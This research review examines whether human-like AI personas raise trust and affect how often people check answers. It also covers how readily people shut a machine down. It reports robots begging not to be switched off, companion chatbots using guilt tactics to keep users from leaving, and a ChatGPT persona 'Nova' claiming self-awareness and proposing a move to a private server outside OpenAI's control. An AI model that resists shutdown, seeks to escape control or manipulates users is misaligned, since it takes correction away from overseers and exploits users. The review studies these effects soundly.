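|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.30 | 2.82 |
| Medium | 5.79 | 3.48 |
| High | 5.52 | 3.06 |

The medium version scored significantly higher than the low one on both measures. Rahman and Desai report that it beat both extremes, forming an inverted U in which ratings rise with personality and then fall. The results support this for how intelligent and likeable people found the chatbot. But the difference in trust between the medium and high versions could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust a very expressive chatbot less.

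The study also doesn't show that people distrust a chatbot for being too human-like. The most expressive version was rated less human-like on average than the medium one, although that difference was not significant either. Infobae quotes Desai as saying users probably saw a machine working hard to be human, and that nobody likes someone who tries too hard. His team also found that several popular models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly expressive by default.

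The low version poorly represents a plain interface, because the researchers set every trait low, including conscientiousness and emotional stability. It may have seemed careless as well as reserved. A brief but careful assistant might have done better.

People also tended to trust the chatbot more when its personality resembled their own, with a correlation of 0.29. Part of that link arises because people trusted the medium version most, and it was also the closest to most participants' personalities. After allowing for which version each person used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, and this was barely statistically significant.

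### Why the results differ

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found more positive effects than the largest recent experiment. Haresamudram and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 78 robot studies, with about 6,000 people, which found that human-likeness had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses, including trust. By a common convention, "medium" means about half a standard deviation, which is at least four times the largest average difference consistent with the trust game results in the ten-country study. Another meta-analysis they describe, of 108 samples and about 11,000 people who dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI, also found a positive effect on trust.

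Findings may differ partly because some studies measure correlations while others test design changes. *Bridging the trust gap* pools correlations from 40 publications and finds that people who see a chatbot as more human-like trust it more. Reani and colleagues found the same correlation, but their design changes did not significantly affect trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a literature review, includes both kinds of study. In one, existing users of voice assistants who saw their assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more. Four experiments in the review that varied human-like features had mixed results, and several found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions.

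The results also depend on how much the systems being compared differ. A robot with a face may differ greatly from a metal arm, whereas all the chatbots in the ten-country study ran on the same fluent model. Published studies probably also overstate the effect, since journals tend to prefer positive findings and a small study is more likely to be published if it happens to find a large difference.

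The kind of interaction may also matter. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that human-likeness affected trust more when the AI acted as a servant than as a collaborator, and more when people dealt with the AI remotely. Reani and colleagues' financial adviser was also remote, but its design made no significant difference to trust.

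Researchers disagree about whether human-like features increase trust when the stakes are high. According to the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, four articles agree that patients put more trust in robots and chatbots that have human-like traits. In *Faces of AI*, Kummer and Bick (2025) instead predict that human-like features will increase engagement in a low-stakes setting such as a shop but reduce trust in healthcare. They propose to test this by varying both the design and the setting in one experiment, which would be more informative than comparing separate studies of shops and hospitals, because those differ in much besides the stakes.

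The link between perceived human-likeness and trust seems weaker among users who know more about the subject, at least in finance. In the financial-advice experiment, participants rated their own knowledge from 1 to 7. The researchers estimated that each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among those who rated their knowledge at about 2.3, and about 0.17 points more among those at about 5.6. People who know the subject can judge the advice itself, so they may rely less on their impression of the adviser.

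People who trusted the adviser's ability more thought its recommendation less risky. But among knowledgeable people, those who saw the adviser as more human-like tended to think the recommendation riskier. They may have taken its friendliness for a sales pitch. These links are correlations too, and the analysis explains only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Knowledge was also self-reported, so some people counted as knowledgeable may only have been confident.

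The evidence on culture is harder to interpret. Brazilians in the ten-country study reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot and were more willing to use it again and more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version that had a name, emojis and an informal style but no added warmth. The study had about 100 people per version in each country and measured several outcomes, so some differences would probably appear by chance. The researchers treat the national results as exploratory.

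*Bridging the trust gap* reports that human-likeness influences trust more in Eastern cultures, which does not fit well with the Japanese result. The first part of the ten-country study doesn't fit a simple East-West division either. People in Japan and South Korea rated the chatbot about as human-like as people in the United States and Germany did, averaging 3.29 out of 5 across the four countries. The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the scores, and they don't know why the countries divide this way. Experience with chatbots may not be the reason, since how often people used AI made no significant difference.

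Measuring behaviour doesn't settle the disagreement by itself. In the ten-country study, neither people's reported trust nor their behaviour in the game changed significantly on average. In Brazil, people reported more trust, but the conversations didn't test whether they would also have believed more of the chatbot's mistakes.

### Trust after a mistake

The woman with the train ticket forgave Robin's mistake. De Visser and colleagues' experiment suggests that the persona may have helped. People seem to give a human-like adviser some of the leeway they give one another, since everyone makes mistakes. They may expect a machine to be either working or broken, so that one error makes them doubt everything it produces.

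INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* argues the opposite, based on a theoretical paper in the *Academy of Management Review*. It starts from the idea that trust matters only when the other party could choose to help or harm. A name, a gender and a voice can make an AI seem to plan and choose. That may make it seem capable and kind, but it also makes betrayal seem possible, and people find betrayal especially painful. If they expect being let down by a human-like AI to hurt more, they may trust it less from the start. The article says this worry could cancel or outweigh the trust gained from the design, but gives no data.

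The two arguments are partly about different moments. De Visser and colleagues measured how trust declined as advice got worse, while the betrayal argument is mainly about what people fear before anything goes wrong. Both effects could occur, with people trusting a human-like assistant less at first but losing that trust more slowly.

The evidence that people forgive a human-like AI more readily is stronger, though still limited. Krantz and colleagues' robot kept people's trust after a failure only when it could speak. Haresamudram and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "smiling" voice kept trust high despite evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy. The crash with Iris is less relevant because another driver caused it and the car hadn't failed. De Visser and colleagues found that differences between their advisers largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in a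 human-like way. If a plain interface apologises, people might therefore forgive it nearly as readily as a persona.

In the ten-country study's game, the AI could keep everything a player sent, so the game could have revealed a fear of betrayal. If human-likeness only raised that fear, people should have sent less to the most human-like chatbot, but they didn't. Human-likeness may also have increased trust enough to cancel the fear, as the betrayal argument allows, or it may have had neither effect. The chatbot may also not have seemed purposeful enough to betray anyone. The researchers made it friendlier and more informal, but they didn't measure whether people thought it could plan or choose.

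Another limitation is that the experiments on forgiveness mostly tested incompetence, where the adviser gave worse answers but didn't obviously act against anyone. People might forgive Robin for misreading a timetable but be furious if it had invented an early deadline to save the railway money. The human-like persona could increase both the forgiveness and the anger, because mistakes are easier to excuse in a person than in a machine, but deliberate lies are harder.

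An experiment could separate these effects by giving some people a plain assistant and others one with a persona, and having both assistants state the same wrong deadline. Researchers would tell half of each group that the assistant had confused two railways' rules, and the other half that the company had instructed it to discourage refunds. They would need to measure trust before and after the error, because people who trusted the persona more to begin with would have more trust to lose.

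They should also ask whom people blame. According to the INSEAD Knowledge article, people base their trust on the AI when it seems to act for itself, and rely more on its designer when it doesn't. If the same holds for blame, a customer who feels that Robin lied to her may stop using Robin without complaining to the company that told it what to say.

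## Do people check its answers less?

A customer can trust Robin and still check the railway's own page before she travels. Her answers to a trust questionnaire would make her seem more likely to miss an error than a customer who doubts Robin but doesn't check, even though only she would have caught a wrong deadline.

Trust ratings can favour the worse system, so a company that chooses between systems by those ratings may pick one that misleads its users. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. People who heard the case for the theory reported more trust in AI and found the model more informative than people who heard the case against it.

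### What counts as checking

To measure scrutiny, researchers record whether people open the sources behind an answer, verify a claim elsewhere, override the AI's advice, or spot a planted error. All of these measures need careful interpretation. Some people open a source because the subject interests them. Someone who overrides all advice will reject good advice as well as bad. Planted errors give the clearest test, because the researchers know the right answer, but a person may notice an error and not mention it.

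Looking something up can also mislead people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

People seem to trust AI answers that cite sources without checking those sources. In a randomised experiment on AI search with a sample representative of the US population, Aral (2025) found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. Most of the people reassured by an invented link had presumably not opened it, since they would have found nothing there to support the answer.

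### A health assistant that gave false answers

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, named Aida according to a Turkish newspaper report (Sabah, *Yapay zekanın samimi tavrı tehlikeli olabilir! Yanlış sağlık bilgilerine güveni artırıyor*, 2026). Each participant sent Aida one of a set of sample questions and received a false answer. One of these answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

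Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of Aida. Digital Trends reports that one version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. Participants then rated how credible the information was. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's own account of the study, reports that people were more likely to believe the conversational version, even when the answer was blatantly wrong.

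Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. In their account, a conversational style keeps this assumption from coming to mind, so people have one less reason to discount what they read.

Thinking of Aida as cold was a poor reason to discount this answer. Clinical trials can test whether ginger works better than chemotherapy, and an adviser can report their results without intuition or a feeling for emotions. A user who stops thinking of Aida as cold has learned nothing about whether its answer is right. The explanation is also less certain than the effect, because the researchers could randomly assign the style but not people's assumptions about machines. Someone who already believed the answer may have judged the machine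 more generously.

Digital Trends goes further and says that people stop scrutinising what they read once this scepticism fades. Higher credibility ratings don't show that, because a participant could have thought hard about the ginger claim and still found it convincing.

### Being offered a check and choosing one

The same experiment also varied how much help people got in judging the answer. One group got none, and a second saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. A third group could press a button to find out whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to press the button before continuing.

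The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Sabah reports that just offering people the chance to verify made no significant difference either. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button to verify. Among those free to choose whether to press it, McVerry reports that "nearly half" did, while Digital Trends reports exactly half.

People who choose to press a button may already differ from those who don't. In an invented example, suppose half of a group doubts the ginger claim from the start and rates its credibility at 2 out of 7, while the other half rates it at 4. If only the doubters press the button, they will rate the claim two points lower than the others, even if pressing it has no effect on anyone's rating.

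The offer had no clear effect, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If pressing the button lowered a person's rating by two points and half the group pressed it, the group's average should fall by one point. But a smaller fall could easily go unnoticed, because the 477 people were split among four screens, about 120 for each, and only about 60 people would have pressed the button by choice.

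The required button allows a fairer test because chance decided who had to press it, so researchers can compare everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't. But people can press a required button without reading what it shows, much as they dismiss cookie notices.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so a participant who believed none of them would have looked like a perfect checker. Researchers would have to include some true answers to find out whether the verification button helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them suspicious.

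The experiment's design could also show whether fewer people press an optional button when the assistant is chatty. That would be direct evidence of whether a human-like manner reduces checking, whereas the reported effect of style is on belief.

### A friendly persona and a scientific one

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) recorded whether people opened an AI's sources. They wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health and gave each of 57 participants one at random. The friendly persona used emojis, humour and informal language, while the scientific one used technical terms and statistics.

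Participants pressed a button to send each prepared question. They read three replies, one of which contained a factual error. Each reply linked to a mock journal article and a mock popular article, both accurate. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers expected the scientific persona to seem more authoritative, so that people would open fewer of its sources and agree with it more.

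Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened no links. The persona made no significant difference to how many different links people opened. The friendly persona did seem to make people load source pages more often, counting repeat visits to the same page. This is the opposite of what you would expect if people checked a more human-like AI less.

The result is fragile, however. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. Degachi and colleagues analysed the counts with Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average once the model has accounted for known differences between people. Across the whole group, the average was 3.6 page loads and the variance was about 58, or 16 times as much. The model can account for some of that spread, but if the remaining variance was even twice what the method assumes, the effect of the persona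 would no longer be statistically significant. The model also estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people, only 19 of whom had opened a link.

The two personas also differed in authority. In a separate test of the texts, people matched the scientific persona with the role "health expert" 28 times and "health online influencer" 7 times. They matched the friendly persona with "health expert" 11 times and "health online influencer" 21 times. If the friendly persona did prompt more checking, that may be because people sensibly check an influencer more than a doctor. A friendly doctor persona might reduce checking instead.

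The pattern varied with health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Participants with high health literacy behaved as the researchers had predicted and checked more with the friendly persona. Those with low health literacy opened links more often with the scientific persona. They also rated it riskier, at 9.10 on a scale from 3 to 15, compared with 8.14 for the friendly persona. Participants with moderate health literacy rated the friendly persona riskier, at 9.17 compared with 7.67 for the scientific one.

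Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy struggled with the scientific replies and opened the links for help. Some participants did say those replies were hard to understand. If this is right, easy and friendly wording removes a difficulty that prompted people to check. But the low-literacy group had only 17 people, split between two personas, so the explanation needs testing in a much larger group.

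The persona made no significant difference to agreement with the AI, accuracy, trust or satisfaction. With so few people and only three questions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The answers also depended on more than reliance on the AI. In one case, the AI's correct reply listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, and the participant reasoned that these could cause dizziness and so gave a wrong answer the AI had never suggested.

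When people explained their answers, they mentioned the chatbot more than 40 times and the links fewer than 20 times. One participant, who had never used such links, wrote, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place." This reluctance to use links has little to do with a persona, since it would apply equally to a plain search tool.

### Accepting a machine's answer without a persona

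Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction, as when a traveller follows a navigation app down a closed road. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when they failed to notice that the ship was off course. Their navigation system had no friendly manner, so this kind of error can happen without one.

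Similar lapses occur with chatbots. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues describe, people answered medical questions with or without AI and could consult other sources. Those with AI checked less. Searching the web reduced their blind agreement with the AI, but they were still less accurate overall than people without it. But checking less isn't always a mistake. In a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and their results were no worse.

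People may not check an AI's output effectively even when the source is on the same screen. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people AI translations beside the original texts, in an interface with no avatar, voice or persona. Some translations put readability first, while the researchers had revised others to keep more of the original. Participants rated the more faithful translations higher for simple stories, but their ratings showed no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Because they gave a single rating for overall quality, they may have been unable to see what the readable version had lost, or they may have seen it and preferred an easier read.

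Automation bias is therefore the baseline, and a persona's effect is whatever it adds. McVerry mentions a common assumption that AI is more objective and accurate than people. A chatty manner weakens a different assumption, that machines lack human judgement. A user could plausibly credit Robin with both a machine's accuracy and a person's good sense. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a persona could add to automation bias instead of replacing it.

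### What a warm manner adds

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether people check answers separately from whether they believe them. Its 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions using a chatbot with a web search button below it. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, in a style randomly set to warm or neutral. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. They also made each warm answer open with "Amazing question!" and end with a friendly offer to explore the subject further. A browser extension recorded every page participants opened.

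Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, including how much they trusted chatbots in general, and less on the answer. Some people checked every time and others never did. But people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. The warm style seems to have affected what people concluded more than whether they checked.

A warm chatbot could mislead more people than a neutral one even if users check both equally often. Suppose each chatbot gives 100 people a wrong answer, and in both groups 40 people look it up and reject it. If the neutral chatbot convinces 30 of the other 60 and the warm one convinces 40, the warm one has misled ten more people. A company that only counted clicks on sources would see no difference between the two.

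The study probably understates how uncritical people can be. The researchers excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This removed people who weren't trying, but some of them may have been using the chatbot as they do at home. The remaining participants knew that the extension was recording them, which may have made them more diligent. The difference in warmth between the two chatbots was also modest. People rated the warm one at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one at 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly warm. The researchers asked about trust in chatbots after the task, so the task may have influenced the answers.

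Other results on style are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. *Unveiling the nature of generative AI customization* reports that people who customised the style of Google's Gemini found it more credible, but also felt more in control, which in turn strengthened their stated intention to check facts. They may not act on that intention, and the same is true of the promises to check in Cohn and colleagues' study of spoken answers. Still, choosing a style may affect people differently from using a persona that a company designed to please them.

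### When the AI is presented as a colleague

A travel firm might introduce an AI called Robin to its staff as a new colleague and ask them to review the refund letters it drafts. Calling Robin a colleague could make staff less careful, because they may assume it has already checked the dates, or feel rude going over every line. It could also make them more careful, because offices routinely review a new employee's work, whereas few people review a calculator's. Calling Robin a junior colleague might have the opposite effect from calling it a senior one.

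No experiment described here gave reviewers the same work under both labels and counted the errors they missed. The closest is Chen and colleagues' study with planted errors, in which a video presenting AI as a companion didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Anderl and colleagues (2024) in which people were worse at detecting inaccuracies in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. That finding is about format, and adding a job title might have no further effect.

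Researchers could test this directly by giving every reviewer the same 40 letters, ten of them with a wrong deadline, and telling half the reviewers that a colleague called Robin wrote the letters and the other half that a program did. They should count the correct letters that reviewers flag as well as the errors they miss, since a reviewer who flags every letter would miss no errors. They should also record how long each letter takes, because a firm has to pay for the time that careful review takes.

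### Which users and which tasks?

There is reasonably good evidence that people believe wrong answers more when the AI is more human-like, at least in short factual exchanges. One experiment measured credibility and another measured choices. The evidence that people check a more human-like AI's answers less is much weaker. Whether people check seems to depend more on habit than on the AI's manner, and the one persona experiment that counted visits to sources leans towards more checking.

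People who never check a chatbot's answers are the most at risk of acting on a pleasant but wrong one, because they have only their own judgement to catch the error. Knowing about AI and chatbots offers them some protection. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew more about both were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

Checking helps less when the wrong answer is a popular one. Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers had taken each wrong answer from the most common misleading answer in search results, which may explain the difference, since a hasty search could seem to confirm it. A second AI isn't a dependable check either, because teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* often gave up a correct answer when two systems agreed on a wrong one.

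A refund deadline is easy to check because the railway's page gives a single date. Someone who asks Robin to explain a lease or translate a doctor's letter can still miss what Robin left out, even with the original open beside the answer.

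## Does seeing a person make people slower to correct or stop an AI?

Someone who notices that an AI is wrong still has to do something about it. Once the manager at the travel firm knows that Robin has been giving out wrong refund deadlines, she can switch off its refund advice in a minute. But if she and her staff think of Robin as a colleague, she may find it harder to do this than to take down a faulty web page. Researchers have studied an extreme version of her choice, in which people have to switch off a robot while it asks them not to.

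### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a cat-like robot controlled by an experimenter in another room. The robot made clever suggestions to some players and poor ones to others, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told the player to switch it off, and the robot immediately began to beg. Its speech slowed as the player turned the dial to switch it off.

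All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those whose robot had been clever and agreeable took 34.5 seconds on average, while those whose robot had been neither took 11.8 seconds. The two groups whose robot had only one of these traits averaged 15.3 and 17.7 seconds. In a radio report carried by KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalls that participants argued with the robot and apologized to it.

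The groups had only eight or eleven members each, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. They interpret the hesitation as a sign that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive. But participants also had a practical reason to hesitate, because they thought they were about to permanently destroy a program that played well.

Every robot in that experiment begged, so the experiment can't show what difference begging made. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao was sociable with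 half of them, claiming for example to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept strictly to the task with the rest. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of all participants, Nao then said it was scared and begged them not to.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who heard the plea but still switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no plea. These averages leave out people who never tried to switch it off, so they may understate how reluctant people were.

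The robot's sociable manner had much less effect than its plea, and made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People who heard the plea and still switched the robot off took longer if it had been businesslike (14.4 seconds) than if it had been sociable (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's emotional outburst confused people because it had shown no emotion before. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and liking it more was associated with more stress after the decision. A friendly persona may therefore make stopping a machine more unpleasant without making people slower to do it.

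The closest thing to a replication comes from Hungary. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students at the start to switch Nao off once they had finished a task with it. When they were about to do so, Nao said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five did not switch it off at that point, including some who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured those who held back that switching Nao off wouldn't harm it, and they apparently then switched it off.

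| Experiment | Experimenter's words | Robot's response | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | An order to switch it off | Begged | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | An offer to switch it off | Objected | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | An offer to switch it off | Stayed silent | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | An instruction given before the task | Objected | 35 of 106, including people who were unsure |

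Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first experiment and the other two, because if about a third of people tended to refuse, a group of 38 would very rarely include no refusals. The wording of the instruction may explain some of it. Bartneck's participants got a direct order at the moment of decision, while Horstmann's got an offer, which they rated on average about halfway between a request and a free choice. The Hungarian students had been given an instruction, but some minutes earlier, and they could easily ask the experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition in the same room. The robots and their pleas also differed.

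Őrsi and colleagues also tested whether being in charge makes people firmer. Some students had supervised the robot during the task, some had worked with it as equals, and the rest had only talked to it. Ten of the 35 supervisors left it on, compared with 13 of the 38 equals and 12 of the 33 who had only talked, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster than others, and those who gave in took longer. This gives some reason to expect that the manager would hesitate less than her staff, but the groups were too small to show whether she would be more likely to go through with it.

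### Compassion, surprise and obedience

Leaving a robot on isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done it, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two were afraid of doing something wrong, two wondered whether the robot would continue interacting, and one was surprised.

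The most common reasons were moral, and in that laboratory they were reasonable. Nao was doing no harm, and the participants lost nothing by leaving it on. Someone who thought there was even a small chance that it could be frightened could sensibly give it the benefit of the doubt. But if the travel firm's manager spares Robin, her customers will go on missing their refunds. None of these experiments used a robot that was causing damage, so they can't show how many people would leave a harmful machine running because it pleaded with them.

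Surprise may explain some of the hesitation. In interviews after the Hungarian experiment, 51 of the 106 students said the plea had surprised them and 27 said they had felt uncertain. Students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, as were those who had felt less comfortable with it. This doesn't fit the idea that they spared the robot out of affection. Őrsi and colleagues can't tell whether these students froze or did as the robot asked. If surprise was the cause, the effect would probably fade as people heard the plea repeatedly.

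Obedience can make people hesitate to stop a machine, or it can make them act against one. A student who turns to the experimenter for advice is doing what most employers would want from a junior employee who isn't sure whether to stop a machine. But people can also obey when someone in authority tells them to harm a robot, even if they feel sorry for it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urges people to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks. When the student was a robot, every participant went up to the highest voltage, although they showed compassion for it and were uncomfortable. In another experiment, everyone followed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer.

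Hesitation can matter even when people eventually stop the machine. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people took about five seconds longer to switch off a robot when it pleaded to stay on. A drone flying at ten metres a second would travel about 50 metres in that time. People might react faster if they could see the drone heading for someone, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Dying, sleeping and saying goodbye

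People can see a shutdown as a death even when the machine has no face or voice. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and seemed to follow their work. The students then pressed its off button. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as is normal for robots, and most of these students described the arm as if it had "died". For the other half, the arm slowly folded inward before the motors stopped, and most said that it "went to sleep". This second group also found the arm more likeable, intelligent and lifelike than the first group did.

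The researchers asked everyone to press the button and studied how they interpreted what happened, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gentler shutdown makes people more willing to stop a machine. It might, if people avoid the button because they don't want to "kill" anything. But the gentler shutdown's movement also made the arm seem more alive, which could make people more reluctant to stop it the next time.

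There seems to be no published experiment in which people have to shut down a language model that objects. The robot studies may underestimate the effect such a model could have, because Nao had one fixed plea, while a language model can use whatever the user has told it. The nearest evidence is research on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Some chatbots asked why the user was leaving, ignored the farewell, or described grabbing the user by the arm. Five of the six companies in the study used such tactics. The researchers tested six kinds, and with each one people stayed longer and exchanged more messages than in the control conditions.

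Some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out, so those who stayed longer weren't always enjoying the company. Some may have stayed to argue, as Bartneck's participants did before turning the dial. Leaving a chat is also a much smaller act than stopping a system, because the user can come back and the chatbot keeps running for everyone else.

### Three people with technical backgrounds

Knowing how these systems work may not prevent this kind of reluctance. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language when he came to believe that it was sentient. He published conversations in which LaMDA generated text comparing being switched off to death, and he argued that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google rejected his claims, suspended him and later dismissed him.

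If Google had accepted that proposal, a model could have blocked a safety test by generating a refusal. But Lemoine took his concerns to his managers and then to the public, and he didn't tamper with the system. Oversight depends on testers who speak up. Because he believed LaMDA was a person, he wanted to limit what Google could do to the model, but he also scrutinised the company more.

A software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years published an account of a similar experience in early 2023. He had laughed at Lemoine and thought of language models as glorified autocomplete. Then he created a character from a one-line description on a chatbot site, talked to her for hours at a time and fell in love. When she asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt she was right. He ended the discussion by telling her that he had no access to the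 model's code. He later admitted that he might not have been able to resist letting her out if she had been a powerful AI.

The engineer knew the difference between a model and a persona, and he used it to defend the character. He credited her personality for every brilliant reply and blamed the mistakes on the clumsy system she ran on. When a reply made no sense, he regenerated it until he got something clever. This let him set aside evidence that should have lowered his opinion of her. He even planned to train another model on their conversations so that she could live on with a better memory. He became disillusioned when he restarted the chat with the same description and got a character who boasted about manipulating people.

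In the third case, from 2025, a man over 60 with a background in robotics had spent a week talking to a ChatGPT character called Nova, which claimed to be self-aware and asked for his help to survive. He tried to check this by asking friends to question it sceptically, but it stayed in character. Nova then proposed that he put it in touch with a relative who worked in technology, and suggested moving it to a private server outside OpenAI's control.

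The relative spoke to Nova over the phone, through ChatGPT's voice interface. When he told the system to drop the role and explain how it generated personas, it neutrally described itself as a language model. The man was upset that his relative might be destroying Nova, and the system promptly resumed the Nova role and agreed with him. The relative then had the system play one character after another, including one who spoke stupidly. After watching this, the man stopped believing in Nova and said he was embarrassed.

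Nova's "confession" that it wasn't self-aware was no better as evidence than its earlier claims, because the same model had generated both to suit what people were asking for. The relative later accepted that he couldn't tell whether it was self-aware. But the demonstration was still relevant to the man's decision, because he had been trying to rescue one particular individual and saw that a typed request could replace that individual with someone else.

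These accounts show that a technical background doesn't reliably protect people, and the two later ones describe the steps in useful detail. They can't show how common the experience is, because engineers who chatted with the same systems and felt nothing had no story to publish. They also can't show that the persona was the cause. The 2023 engineer was depressed and had just come out of a relationship, and nobody knows how he would have responded to a plainer chatbot. Both he and the man who believed in Nova changed their minds, and people who still believe would probably tell the story differently. None of the three controlled an off switch, so the accounts are evidence of what people wanted to do, and none includes a failed shutdown.

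### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to switch off GPT-4o, a model that many people liked, and made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and it did so despite new protests.

Some of the protesters felt they had lost someone. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the old model to a close friend. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), researchers classified 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

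Other users complained that OpenAI had removed the model without warning after they had spent a long time learning its quirks and building work routines around it. Ninety-three posts (6.3%) expressed both this practical dependence and a personal attachment. Many users also objected to losing the choice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts by subject. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Another 11% were about collective action, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. Many of the protesters were therefore trying to hold a company to account, which is a kind of oversight.

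*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests seeing the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The post counts don't support that description of the whole movement, since nearly three-quarters of the 1,482 posts showed no sign of personal attachment. But attached users may not write about everything they feel, and may prefer to complain about productivity because it sounds more respectable. Both collections leave out users who never posted, so they can't show what share of ChatGPT's users had become attached.

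The protests probably delayed the withdrawal by about six months, because OpenAI reversed its decision soon after they began. It is hard to say whether users' attachment influenced that reversal, because grieving users, users whose work routines had broken and users who wanted a choice all asked for the model back at the same time, and many of them were paying customers. Broken routines and demand for choice might be enough to make a company restore a discontinued spreadsheet program. OpenAI did eventually retire the model, so users' attachment was not enough to prevent its withdrawal.

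The August withdrawal was also a product change, not an emergency stop, so users could oppose it without disregarding a danger. The later dispute comes closer to a conflict over safety. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls GPT-4o "overly agreeable" and reports that users revolted partly because its replacement seemed cold. A model that agrees too readily will sometimes confirm a user's mistakes, and the users who most enjoy the agreement may object most loudly when a company tries to correct it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

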